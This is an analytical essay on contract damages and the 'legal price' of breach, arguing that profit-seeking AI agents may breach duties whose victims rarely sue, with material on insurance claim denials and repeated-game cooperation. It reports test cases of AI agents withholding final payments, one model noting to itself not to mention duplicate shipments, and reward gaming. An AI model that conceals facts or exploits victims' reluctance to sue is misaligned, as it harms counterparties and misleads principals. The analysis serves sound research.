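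Contract damages rarely cover distress. The *Restatement* excludes it unless the breach also caused bodily harm or the contract was of a kind that made serious distress particularly likely. Nehf, an Indiana law professor, noted in the 1990s that his state's courts refused contract damages for emotional distress and lost reputation, however real the injury. English courts make an exception for contracts meant to give pleasure or peace of mind. In *Jarvis v Swans Tours* (1973), a man whose skiing holiday fell far short of what the brochure promised recovered £125, about twice what he had paid for it.

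Craswell explains why victims might not want compensation for disappointment. Suppose a photographer ruins a couple's wedding pictures. The couple are unhappier but no poorer, so they need money no more than before. They would be foolish to pay a higher price for the photographs in exchange for a cash payment if the pictures were ruined. But they would still want the photographer to be careful, and a photographer who owes nothing for their disappointment has less reason to be careful.

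Many victims resent the breach itself as well as the loss it causes. Wilkinson-Ryan and Hoffman (2010), in *Breach Is for Suckers*, report that ordinary people see breach as morally wrong and deny that expectation damages make up for the moral harm. People can disagree about whether this resentment belongs in a measure of loss. If it does, hardly any real buyers are like the textbook buyer, who is indifferent between the part and the money.

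### The cost of getting paid

A buyer with a perfect claim still has to pay for a lawyer. In the United States each side normally bears its own legal fees, so a buyer who spends $2,000 to win $3,000 ends up with $1,000. In England the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, but that rule barely applies to small claims, generally those of up to £10,000. The machine-part claim would be one of them, so buyers in England would bear most of their own legal fees, as in the United States.

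Delay further reduces the award's value. Lukaszewski left in September 1978, and her case, over about a thousand dollars, went through three courts before ending with the supreme court's decision in April 1983. If the machine-part buyer could earn 8% a year on its money, $3,000 paid two years after the breach would be worth only about $2,570 at the date of breach. English courts can add interest to damages, and English businesses can charge a high statutory rate on overdue commercial debts. American rules vary by state, and many states grant interest for the period before judgment more readily when the sum owed was fixed from the start.

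Some victims do recover much of the cost of waiting. In a Missouri case reprinted in Open Casebook, buyers backed out of a $290,000 restaurant purchase in 2003, and the owner could not resell the restaurant until the following summer, when it sold for $235,000. The owner claimed the $55,000 difference plus taxes, utilities and mortgage interest for the months in between, and the court awarded $95,547.30 in all. An appeals court upheld the award in January 2008, four and a half years after the breach.

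The contract may cap damages. Eric Posner notes that carriers often limit their liability and sell separate insurance for valuable goods. A customer who accepts a cap in return for a lower price has no obvious complaint. But parties may agree to a cap with accidents in mind, and unless it makes an exception for deliberate breach, it also limits what a seller owes for selling the promised goods to someone else. English courts can refuse to enforce an unreasonable cap in a business's standard terms. American courts generally enforce caps between businesses unless the caps are grossly unfair.

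Finally, the party in breach may not have the money to pay damages. If a company owes $3,000 to each of 100 buyers and has $60,000 left for them, each gets $600. The shareholders of a limited company normally do not have to make up the rest.

### The case against full compensation

Some economists argue that full compensation would make victims careless. Klass gives the example of a buyer who can spend $200 on equipment before the goods arrive. If the seller delivers, buying early saves the buyer $40. If the seller breaches, the equipment is useless and the $200 is gone. With a 20% chance of breach, the expected gain from buying early is

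0.8 × $40 − 0.2 × $200 = −$8.

The buyer should therefore wait. But a buyer who expects full expectation damages will buy early, as though delivery were certain, because it can recover both the $200 and the lost saving from the seller if the seller breaches. Craswell suggests that making victims bear, say, 20% of their losses would give them some reason to hold back, though only if they know enough about the risk to act on it.

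Eisenberg and McDonnell (2003), in *Expectation Damages and the Theory of Overreliance*, reply that the damages courts actually award do not fully insure anyone. Because of the certainty rule, *Hadley* and legal fees that the winner cannot recover, they expect victims to spend too little in reliance on a contract more often than too much. This seems right for small commercial contracts, where few buyers would spend freely, counting on a lawsuit they might never bring.

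Even if the worry about careless victims is sound, it concerns only what the victim receives. Cooter and Porat (2002) argue in *Anti-insurance* that, in the standard models, efficient incentives require the party in breach to pay damages and the victim to get none. They propose contracts under which the damages go to a third party, who pays both sides in advance for the right to them. They think this could suit construction, where the builder depends on the customer's cooperation. Under ordinary undercompensation, by contrast, the party in breach usually keeps whatever the victim does not receive. This may make buyers more careful, but it also makes breach cheaper.

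### The legal price

How much cheaper depends on more than the size of the award. The legal price of a breach is what a party can expect to pay for it, after allowing for the chance that the victim never claims, loses or fails to collect:

legal price = chance of a claim × chance that the claim wins × chance of collecting × recoverable loss + the breaching party's own costs.

Each chance assumes that the previous step has happened, so the chance of collecting is the chance that a buyer who has won gets the money. The breaching party's own costs are the lawyers' bills and staff time it expects to spend on the dispute, including any of the winner's fees it may have to pay. Craswell uses the same reasoning when he notes that a 50% chance of paying $200 deters a wrongdoer about as much as a certain payment of $100. Lawmakers can make up for the lower chance of payment by multiplying damages,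 but contract law ordinarily does not.

In the machine part example, suppose the price is still $10,000 but the part is worth $15,000 to the buyer, who can prove only $13,000. The other $2,000 is profit on the new product. If the seller accepts the third party's bid of $14,500 and pays the buyer the provable $3,000 in damages, it is $1,500 better off than if it had delivered. The buyer loses a $5,000 gain and receives $3,000, so it is $2,000 worse off. The breach therefore destroys $500 of value, even though the seller has paid everything a court would order.

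Now suppose the seller estimates a 50% chance that the buyer will sue, a 75% chance that the claim would then succeed and an 80% chance that the buyer would then collect. That gives the seller a 30% chance of paying $3,000, or an expected payment of $900. Leaving aside its own costs, the seller now gains from any bid above $10,900. If it accepts $11,000, its expected gain is $100 and the buyer's expected loss is $4,100.

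| What the seller expects breach to cost | Lowest bid at which breach pays |
|---|---|
| The buyer's whole loss, $5,000 | just over $15,000 |
| The provable loss, $3,000, paid for certain | just over $13,000 |
| A 30% chance of paying $3,000 | just over $10,900 |
| The same, plus $1,000 in expected legal costs | just over $11,900 |

Breach creates value only when the bid exceeds $15,000, so in the last three rows the seller can profit from breaches that waste money. The uncertain payment is a bigger problem than the missing proof. It lowers the threshold by $2,100, about as much as the unprovable profit does, but it would still lower the threshold even if the buyer could prove the whole loss, because a 30% chance of paying $5,000 costs the seller only $1,500 on average.

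The terms of the formula also affect one another. Suppose suing would cost the buyer $2,400 that it cannot recover. With a 60% chance of winning and collecting, a claim for the full $5,000 would be worth $3,000 on average, so the buyer would sue. A claim for $3,000 would be worth only $1,800, so a buyer that cares only about money would drop it. A rule that cuts the recoverable loss by two fifths can therefore eliminate the entire payment. The seller's 50% allows for its uncertainty about the buyer's legal costs and how angry the buyer will be.

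The breaching party's own costs have the opposite effect. Klass points out that litigation expenses can deter even efficient breaches. If a determined buyer were certain to sue and the seller expected to spend $4,000 on its defence, the legal price could exceed the buyer's $5,000 loss. But a seller that is plainly in breach can usually avoid most of that expense by offering the $3,000 at once. Overpricing is therefore less likely than underpricing when the claim is clear and the sum is small. It becomes more likely when the parties disagree about what the contract required, because the seller cannot be sure what offer the buyer would accept.

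### Losses too small to sue over

In many torts the legal price is low even though a court would count the full loss. Craswell describes a factory whose pollution makes life worse for the surrounding landowners. Suppose the pollution costs 10,000 neighbours $40 each, $400,000 in total, and saves the factory $150,000. A factory that expected to pay in full would not pollute.

But hardly anyone will go to court for $40. If one neighbour in 200 sues and they all win, the factory pays 50 people a total of $2,000. Even if it also spent $500 on handling each claim, its legal bill would be only $27,000. It would therefore pollute, gaining $123,000 while its neighbours lost $398,000 after compensation. The factory would profit because so few neighbours sue, even though the courts valued each loss correctly.

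Contracts can have the same structure. A business that withheld thousands of small refunds, like those in the vending-machine tests, would face very few claims. An agent that compared the legal cost of breaching each of its principal's duties would find that many of the cheapest to breach were debts like these.

A class action, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone with a similar claim, can turn 10,000 claims for $40 into one for $400,000. American courts allow such actions fairly widely. Many consumer contracts require customers to bring disputes individually before a private arbitrator, but the factory's neighbours have signed no such contract. In England, claimants in most fields have to opt in to a group claim, and the main exception is competition law. Few people will opt in for $40, so the factory would probably pay less for the same pollution in England than in the United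 States.

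## What happens when agents optimise against the legal price

The polluting factory had only one decision to make, but an agent could manage thousands of duties. If it breached a duty whenever the legal price was low enough, it would tend to breach the ones whose legal price understates the victim's loss.

That would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once people optimise it. The economist Charles Goodhart made the observation about British monetary policy in 1975, and researchers now apply it to any system that pursues a measurable stand-in for a goal. Applied to breach, the argument runs as follows:

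1. Courts use damages as a measure of the victim's loss.
2. The measure is often wrong, by different amounts in different contracts.
3. An agent can predict some of these errors before it decides whether to perform.
4. An agent that seeks profit breaches where the predicted payment is low compared with what breach would bring in.
5. So the breaches that occur are, on average, ones where damages fall further short of the loss than usual.

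The least certain assumption is that agents can predict the errors. Lawyers often disagree about what a court would award. But the legal price also depends on whether the victim will claim, and a large firm has years of records showing which customers complained and which gave up. There is already some evidence that profit-seeking agents breach where it costs them least, as GPT-5.6 Sol did by withholding the final payment in ContractSim.

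The conclusion is fairly modest. Breaches can be worse than average and still do more good than harm.

### Damages that are right on average

Suppose a seller has 1,000 contracts. Breaching any one of them would gain the seller $4,000 and cost the buyer $5,000, a net loss of $1,000. Courts would award $3,000 in half the cases and $7,000 in the other half, perhaps because some judges accept evidence of lost profits that others reject. The average award would be $5,000, the same as the buyer's loss.

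A seller that cannot predict the award expects to pay $5,000 per breach, so it performs all 1,000 contracts. A seller that can predict it breaches the 500 contracts with $3,000 awards. It gains $1,000 on each, and each of those buyers loses $2,000. In total, the seller gains $500,000 and the buyers lose $1 million, so the breaches destroy $500,000 of value.

If the forecast is right only 80% of the time, the seller still breaches 500 contracts, because it expects to pay $3,800 on each contract that looks cheap to breach. It earns only $100,000, because it has to pay $7,000 on about 100 of them. The waste is still $500,000, since each breach wastes $1,000 whatever the court awards. If accuracy falls below 75%, the expected payment rises above $4,000 and the seller goes back to performing.

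Prediction also reveals breaches worth making, as a defender of efficient breach could reply. Suppose courts always award the right amount, and the buyer's loss is $3,000 in half the contracts and $7,000 in the other half. A seller that can't tell the contracts apart again performs them all. With prediction, it breaches the 500 with the smaller loss, pays $3,000 on each and gains $500,000. These buyers lose nothing after compensation, so the whole $500,000 is new value, but the seller's accounts look exactly the same as when it exploited the courts' errors.

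In real contracts, some low awards will reflect low losses and others won't. If half of the low awards do, the policy of breaching where the award is low breaks even with these numbers, because the average loss from a breach is then $4,000, the same as the gain.

Predicting errors in damages awards can also prevent breaches that would create value. If each breach earned the seller $6,000 and cost the buyer $5,000, a seller without forecasts would breach all 1,000 contracts and create $1 million of value. A seller with forecasts would perform the 500 contracts with $7,000 awards, breach the other 500, and create $500,000.

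Whether an agent finds efficient breaches depends largely on what it predicts. When the market price of a part rises, the buyer's loss and the court's award usually rise together, so an agent that forecasts market prices will find many efficient breaches. An agent that forecasts which buyers will give up their claims has no similar tendency, because whether a buyer sues depends on the buyer's wealth, patience and dislike of conflict as well as the size of the loss.

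### Which kind of Goodhart effect this is

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways in which optimising a measure can make it diverge from its goal. In the simplest, called regressional, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so picking cases with extreme values of the measure also picks extreme noise. The 1,000 contracts fit this description, with the buyer's loss as the goal and the courts' errors as the noise.

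*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, suggests that regressional effects are the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' theorem to allow for the noise. A seller that cared about the buyer's loss could do this by treating an unusually low award as partly a mistake and assuming that the real loss was closer to average. But a seller that cares only about the payment has no reason to make this correction, because it only wants to pay less.

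A closer match is Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effect, which they class as adversarial. It is named after a story, possibly untrue, that British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. Someone in authority ties an incentive to a measure, and the person responding pursues the measure in ways that undermine the goal. Damages are such an incentive, added to the seller's existing wish for profit. In the milder version, the agent only selects among existing cases, as the seller with forecasts does, and so makes the regressional error worse. In the other version, the agent acts on the measure directly, as the cobra breeders did.

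Extremal effects, in which a measure fails outside the range where people tested it, are plausible but harder to demonstrate. Low damages may have done little harm while most people performed anyway, but that would be poor evidence about agents that check whether to perform each duty. Causal effects, in which the regulator's intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal, fit worst. An example is building so many windmills on a windy site that they slow the wind. Here the seller's conduct, rather than the regulator's, breaks the link between award and loss.

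The harm from optimising against the legal price depends on the size of that price's largest errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which over-optimising a measure is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, and that a long-tailed distribution of gaps favours the strong form.

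Uncompensated losses could well have a long tail, because the rule in *Hadley* excludes unusual losses, some of which are very large. Suppose a seller breaches 100 contracts, and each breach brings in $1,000 and has a legal price of $500. Ninety-nine buyers lose $800 each, and one loses $200,000 because its factory stands idle. The 99 ordinary breaches create $19,800 of value and the last one destroys $199,000. The seller's forecasts of the legal price would not single out the last buyer, because that price is the same for every buyer.

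### What the legal price leaves out

The legal price leaves out some losses, such as most distress and profits that the buyer can't prove. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models such omissions in general, using a person who values several things that compete for limited resources and gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. If the robot's optimisation converges, everything the objective omits ends at its lowest possible level, because until then the robot can give up a little more of it to gain something the objective includes.

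In contract law, an agent that minimises damages has an incomplete objective because it considers only the losses that courts will count. Its principal profits from what is left out, at the buyers' expense. Suppose a seller is one part short and must fail to supply one of two buyers. The first would lose $5,000 but could prove only $3,000 of it. The second would lose $3,100 and could prove all of it. The agent chooses not to supply the first buyer, which saves its principal $100 but adds $1,900 to the total loss.

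Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the stronger result that, under fairly general conditions including diminishing returns, optimising an incomplete objective eventually makes the person worse off without limit, provided that the omitted items can fall far enough. This applies less well to breach, because a buyer's loss from one contract is usually limited and the buyer can deal with someone else next time, whereas the person in the model can act only through the robot.

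### Making a breach cheap

So far the seller has taken the legal price as given and looked for places where it is low. It could also lower the price. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI training, reserves the term "adversarial Goodhart" for cases where a system actively manipulates its measure, and treats the models it studied as too weak to do this. Models have improved a great deal since. In Andon Labs' tests, Grok 4.7 wrote itself a note not to mention duplicate shipments, which was a simple way to make a claim by the supplier less likely.

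An agent could find such methods without anyone intending it to. Lemley and Casey describe a drone that engineers were training to fly to the centre of a circle. Whenever it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone learned to fly out when it was near the edge, because being carried was the quickest way to the centre. An agent rewarded for low legal costs might similarly learn that slow replies lead to fewer claims.

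In the 1,000-contract example, the seller could put a clause in every contract capping damages at $3,000. If courts enforced it, the seller would breach all 1,000 contracts and the waste would double to $1 million. Delay could have the same effect. If slow replies and repeated requests for documents made half of the buyers with $7,000 claims give up, the expected payment on each of those contracts would fall to $3,500, below the $4,000 that each breach brings in. The seller would then breach them too, and the buyers who gave up would each lose the full $5,000.

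A firm can target people who are unlikely to sue by breaching its contracts with them or by seeking them out as customers. Hoffman, in *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?*, quotes the law professor Jennifer Oliva's warning that AI lets health insurers use past claims to detect patients who won't appeal or won't live long enough to finish an appeal. Her warning is about what the technology makes possible and is not evidence that insurers do it.

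The right fix depends on whether sellers are finding breaches that are already cheap or acting to make them cheap. If courts awarded exactly $5,000 every time, a seller could no longer profit by forecasting awards, but it could still profit from a cap or from delay. Manipulation may also give the victim another legal argument, because American law implies a duty of good faith and fair dealing in every contract, and deliberate obstruction is easier to challenge on that ground than a mere decision to breach.

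### Denied health insurance claims

American health insurance is the closest existing case. An insurer breaches its contract with a patient if it refuses a claim the policy covers, but it can lawfully refuse a claim the policy doesn't cover. Insurers make millions of these decisions, often with the help of software, and the amount at stake for each patient is usually small compared with the cost of a lawsuit.

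*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the American health policy research organisation KFF, covers bills for treatment already given under plans that people buy through the federal marketplace, HealthCare.gov. The other figures below concern prior authorisation, the approval that an insurer requires before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers private plans for people in Medicare, the public programme mainly for older Americans. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives newer figures for the largest insurers, including those that run Medicaid plans for people on low incomes. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the health department's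 inspector general (HHS OIG), covers requests for admission to nursing facilities.

| Decisions | Denied | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded at least in part | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthCare.gov, in-network bills, 2024 | 19% | under 1% | about a third | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, all requests, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage, nursing-facility admission, June 2024 | 12% | 18% | 95% | HHS OIG |
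| Medicare Advantage, standard requests, 2025 | 12% | not given | 67% | KFF |
| Medicaid managed care, standard requests, 2025 | 14% | not given | 47% | KFF |
| HealthCare.gov, standard requests, 2025 | 18% | not given | 43% | KFF |

These figures imply a very low legal price for denying a valid claim. A successful appeal generally gets the patient only what the insurer already owed. If patients with valid Medicare Advantage requests appealed 11.5% of denials and won every time, an insurer that denied every valid request would have to approve only about one in nine. On HealthCare.gov, patients appealed at least 262,982 of roughly 85 million denials, or about 0.3%. Patients probably appeal denials of large and well-founded claims more often, so the legal price as a share of the money owed is likely to be higher.

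The figures don't show how often insurers denied valid claims. On HealthCare.gov, only 5% of the reasons insurers gave for in-network denials concerned medical necessity. Another 25% were administrative, a category that includes duplicate bills and missing information, and 36% were listed as "other". Reversals are also ambiguous because, as KFF points out, a successful appeal may mean the first request lacked the right documents.

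The range is especially wide for nursing facilities, where insurers reversed about 17% of all denials and patients never appealed another 82%. If every reversal corrected a mistake, anywhere from 17% to about 99% of denials could have been wrong. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the 95% success rate is a poor guide to the denials that nobody appealed. Appeals also succeeded less often for other care after a hospital stay. ASHE, a society for hospital engineers, reports from a companion study that insurers reversed only 36% of appealed denials for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation.

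Comparisons between insurers also need to account for how many requests each one receives. In 2024 UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of Medicare Advantage requests and Elevance 4.2%, the highest and lowest rates among the large firms that KFF compared. But Elevance received three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both denied about 13 requests for every 100 members.

### The lawsuits over algorithmic denial

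The main lawsuit is *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, which patients and their families filed in Minnesota in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used a program called nH Predict to deny care, although the policy documents promised decisions by "clinical services staff" and "physicians". The insurance critic Wendell Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, explains that the program compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. After Lokken, who was 91, broke a leg and an ankle, the insurer covered about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died.

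The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90% error rate comes from the complaint. The figure is the share of challenged denials that UnitedHealth reversed, so it has the same selection problem as the inspector general's 95%. The complaint also alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed and that the company knew this. If a court accepted that allegation, the case would nearly be an example of the Goodhart argument, with an insurer denying care partly because few patients would appeal.

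No court has decided that question. A judge dismissed several claims because federal law displaced them but let the claims for breach of contract and bad faith continue. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and what savings the company expected. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes coverage decisions, and the order left that dispute for later. The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests that the program may have contributed, but the increase could also reflect other changes the company made in those years.

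Even the patients say that nH Predict forecasts how long someone will need care, not whether they will appeal. HHS OIG found that naviHealth denied 14% of nursing-facility requests, compared with 11% where insurers handled requests themselves, and that insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. It did not attribute those denials to an algorithm. Potter reports that Humana faces a similar suit over nH Predict and that Cigna is defending one over a different system, PxDx, which allegedly let doctors reject claims in batches at about one a second. The public data therefore establish that denial costs insurers little and that many appealed denials are overturned, but it remains an allegation that insurers choose denials for their low cost.

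The patients have also proposed a way to pursue claims that are too small to bring individually. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), they argue that everyone in the proposed class overpaid for insurance, because their premiums paid for a human review they did not get. If the court accepted this, members could recover without each proving what care they had lost. UnitedHealth wants to respond with the filed-rate doctrine, which bars court challenges to prices filed with a regulator.

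### Corrections by courts, regulators and victims

Predictable errors in damages might not last, because courts can change a rule, and one decision can alter the legal price of thousands of later breaches. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer some theoretical support for this. In their model, a person who keeps revising a robot's objective to include whatever currently matters most can make steady gains, even though the objective is always incomplete. This result requires that the robot not waste resources and that it change the world slowly compared with the time people take to react.

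An agent can revise its breach policy overnight, but courts are much slower. Under the schedule in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026), the *Lokken* plaintiffs have until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, four years after it began. The person in the model also sees everything the robot has done before revising the objective, whereas courts see only the disputes that victims bring. An agent that breaches where victims are unlikely to sue therefore keeps the worst errors away from the judges who could correct them.

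Regulators can raise the legal price directly, without waiting for a lawsuit. When a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer, though the patient still has to make the first appeal. KFF reports that the inspector general has suggested automatic review makes insurers look more carefully at appeals and may explain why more of them succeed than in Medicaid or on HealthCare.gov. Federal rules that took effect for 2024 also barred these insurers from applying stricter criteria than traditional Medicare. Their denial rate rose that year from 6.4% to 7.7%, though it might have risen further without the rules.

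Victims can use prediction too, but how much it helps depends on why the legal price is low. In the 1,000-contract example, a buyer that knows a court would award only $3,000 can't increase the award, but it could pay the seller to perform. Breach would gain the seller $1,000 and cost the buyer $2,000, so a payment of $1,500 would leave both better off. That avoids the net loss from breach, but the buyer has paid extra for something it was already owed, and the seller has a reason to look for more contracts it can threaten to break. Courts sometimes set aside payments obtained by such threats, though the buyer would have to sue to get its money back.

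Prediction is more useful to people who would win a claim but do not make one. If patients' agents told them the odds and wrote their appeals, patients might appeal, say, 60% of nursing-facility denials instead of 18%. Even if weaker cases lowered the success rate from 95% to 70%, insurers would have to reverse 42% of these denials instead of 17%. Hoffman expects firms to respond by shortening notice periods and tightening documentation requirements, which would give them grounds to reject claims without considering their merits. He also expects firms to keep an information advantage, because they can learn from all their past disputes how hard each customer is likely to fight.

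## Repeated dealing between the same parties

A customer who will never sue can still take its business elsewhere. The legal price of a breach doesn't include this threat, but many firms rely on the threat far more than on the courts. *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (Macaulay, 1963) draws on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms, mostly in Wisconsin. Only five of 12 purchasing agents had ever been in a contract dispute in which both sides had lawyers, and none had seen one go through a trial. One purchasing agent said that people don't read contract clauses at each other "if you ever want to do business again".

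Macaulay warned that his sample might be unrepresentative. He attributed the pattern partly to personal ties. Salesmen had to face angry customers, and some had dealt with the same purchasing agent for 25 years. An AI agent would have few such ties, but the prospect of losing future orders can restrain even an agent that cares only about profit.

### What a relationship is worth

Suppose the seller of the machine part supplies the same buyer with one part every month and makes a profit of $1,000 on each. Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the seller gives to next month's profit compared with this month's. It is below 1 because later money is worth less and because the relationship might end anyway. If a breach would make the buyer leave for good, it costs the seller δ × $1,000 next month, δ² × $1,000 the month after, and so on. These losses add up to δ/(1−δ) times the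 monthly profit, so performance pays if

one-time gain from breach ≤ δ/(1−δ) × profit per period.

With δ = 0.9, the relationship is worth $9,000 to the seller. The third party's bid of $14,500 is $4,500 more than the buyer's price. If the seller accepted the bid and paid the buyer no compensation, it would gain $4,500 and lose $9,000, so it delivers to the buyer even if there are no courts.

This assumes the seller never replaces the buyer. If the seller finds an equally good customer after missing two months of sales, it loses only $900 + $810 = $1,710, and the breach is worthwhile.

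Real firms seem to protect their more valuable relationships. *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements* (Ghosh and Ray, 2023) cites research on Kenyan rose exporters during political violence. The exporters cut back on promised deliveries, but less so for customers they had supplied for longer.

### Breach with compensation

A firm may forgive a trading partner that pays for its breach. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to be able to cancel orders freely if they covered the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. The law would have given the seller its lost profit as well, yet all 17 sales staff he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected when he called cancellation a breach, because they didn't think it was wrong.

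Suppose the machine-part buyer stays if the seller promptly pays the $3,000. Paying is cheaper than losing a $9,000 relationship, so the seller pays without being sued. It then breaches only for bids above $13,000, which is the efficient threshold. A buyer who left after any breach would deter some efficient breaches, because the seller would turn down every bid below $19,000, even from someone with a much better use for the part.

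This no longer holds when the seller can easily replace the buyer. If losing the buyer costs only $1,710, the seller prefers to keep the $3,000 and lose the buyer. It will breach for any bid above $11,710, including bids from people who value the part less than the buyer does.

It is unclear how far this forgiveness extends. Macaulay's examples were mostly of buyers who no longer needed the goods, and a buyer might be less forgiving of a seller who backed out for a better price. ContractSim allowed no refunds, so it can't show whether AI agents forgive a party that breaches but pays compensation.

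### Profits worth protecting

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Klein and Leffler studied sellers who can pass off poor goods as good ones. They assumed that no court would intervene and that managers place no value on honesty. In a perfectly competitive market, the price only just covers costs, so a seller loses no future profit by cheating and would cheat even if every customer found out immediately. Customers who expect this will pay only for the lowest quality they can check before buying.

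Good quality therefore requires a price above cost, a premium that Klein and Leffler call "protection money". With δ = 0.9, a seller that could gain $4,500 by cheating needs a profit of at least $500 a month to stay honest. If it can replace a lost buyer after two months, it needs about $2,630 a month.

Such profits should attract competitors. In Klein and Leffler's account, firms compete the profits away by spending on things that lose their value if customers leave, such as a sign with the firm's name or a carpet cut to fit one shop. The premium then gives only a normal return on this spending, which works like collateral.

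AI agents could shrink both the premium and the collateral. Hadfield and Koh note in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) that agents with low search costs may intensify competition between sellers. This would lower prices, but a buyer's agent that always took the lowest quote might end up with the suppliers who have least to lose by breaching. A business that runs mainly on rented software also has few assets that would lose value if its customers left.

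### Why performance is only one possible outcome

The condition shows when performance can be worthwhile, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will perform. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own conduct. The folk theorem holds that parties who deal with each other indefinitely and care enough about the future have a great many equilibria. Roughly, any arrangement that leaves each of them better off than mutual breach can be one. A price that gives nearly all the gains from trade to either the seller or the buyer could therefore last.

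Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove in *CoopEval* that repeated play can sustain cooperation if everyone returns to uncooperative play once anyone departs from the arrangement. They point out that constant defection also remains an equilibrium. In commerce, a buyer who expects no delivery places no orders, and a seller who expects no more orders has no reason to deliver.

They also tested six language models, telling each to maximise its own points. One of the games was the prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate, but each gains by defecting. Each player scored 2 if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, it scored 3 and the other player scored 0. After each round there was an 80% chance of another. Defecting against a cooperator therefore gained 1 point immediately but risked losing 1 point in each later round. There would be four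 later rounds on average, so cooperating could easily earn more points overall.

Across four such games, the models achieved 7% of the possible gains from cooperation when they met once and 59% when they kept the same partner. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which the models that earned more became more common. The figure rose to 99% when models kept the same partner, but when they met only once, the more cooperative models disappeared. Competition for profit therefore need not favour breach if the parties expect to keep dealing with each other.

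Changing the chance of another round to 70% or 90% made little difference to cooperation between lasting partners. In this prisoner's dilemma, cooperation can be in a player's interest whenever that chance is at least 50%, so even a perfectly rational player would not necessarily have acted differently. The result therefore doesn't show that the models ignored future rounds.

### The last order

If both sides know which order is the last, the seller has no future business to lose by breaching it. A buyer who foresees this won't place that order, which makes the one before it the last, and the same reasoning carries back to the first. Economists call this unravelling. Klein and Leffler conclude that no premium can prevent it when everyone knows the final date. A premium can still prevent it if buyers know only that the seller will stop some day.

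An agent that can calculate exactly might breach well before the last order. Suppose the seller could gain $4,500 by breaching any order. It performs when seven more orders are to come, because the profits from them are worth $4,695 to the seller now, but it breaches when six are to come, because those profits are worth only $4,217. The buyer's agent can do the same calculation and stop ordering just before that point, which gives the seller a reason to breach even earlier.

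Human firms also behave differently once a relationship is over. Macaulay thought the most common business contract cases to reach the appeal courts probably involved dealers whose manufacturer had ended their franchise. These dealers had lost a great deal and had no future business to protect. The chance of a claim, and so the expected legal cost of a breach, may therefore rise just as the relationship stops deterring one. This would do little to protect a small final payment, which is not worth suing over.

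*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports on 25 models that played games with a stated number of rounds, usually ten. The table shows how often some of the models cooperated in the ten-round cooperation games.

| Player | Before the last round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% to 100% in round 1, then declining | 57% |
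| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% in round 1, above 54% through round 9 | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | under 3% in every round | under 3% |
| People in earlier experiments | declining | typically 10% to 20% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaved much like GPT-5.6 Sol, which withheld final payments in ContractSim. Neither model defected from the start, though a strict calculator facing an equally strict partner would have. The figures for the two larger models are imprecise because Affonso ran each of them only once against each programmed opponent in each game. Newer models have since replaced both.

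Smaller models may not plan around the last round of a game. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that a model with 32 billion parameters cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, but no model it tested reasoned backwards from the last round. Greater ability could therefore make breach more common near the end of a relationship. The Claude result shows that this isn't inevitable, though Affonso could not tell whether those models valued cooperation for its own sake or just didn't reason backwards.

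Leaving the end open seems to help sustain cooperation. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), models played 15 rounds without knowing when the game would stop, and average cooperation stayed between 89% and 95%. Firms can do something similar with rolling orders. This becomes risky if one side learns privately that the end is near, for example because its principal plans to drop a product, while the other side goes on trusting it.

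### Faster orders and easier exits

AI agents could place smaller orders more often. Suppose the goods are divisible and the parties replace each monthly order with four weekly ones. If the buyer notices a breach at once, the seller can gain only $1,125 from it instead of $4,500. If finding a new buyer still takes two months, the breach costs the seller about $1,780 in lost profit, so it performs. But if agents can also find a new buyer in two weeks, the loss falls to about $480, and breach is profitable again. Smaller orders therefore deter breach only if ordering speeds up more than finding a new buyer does.

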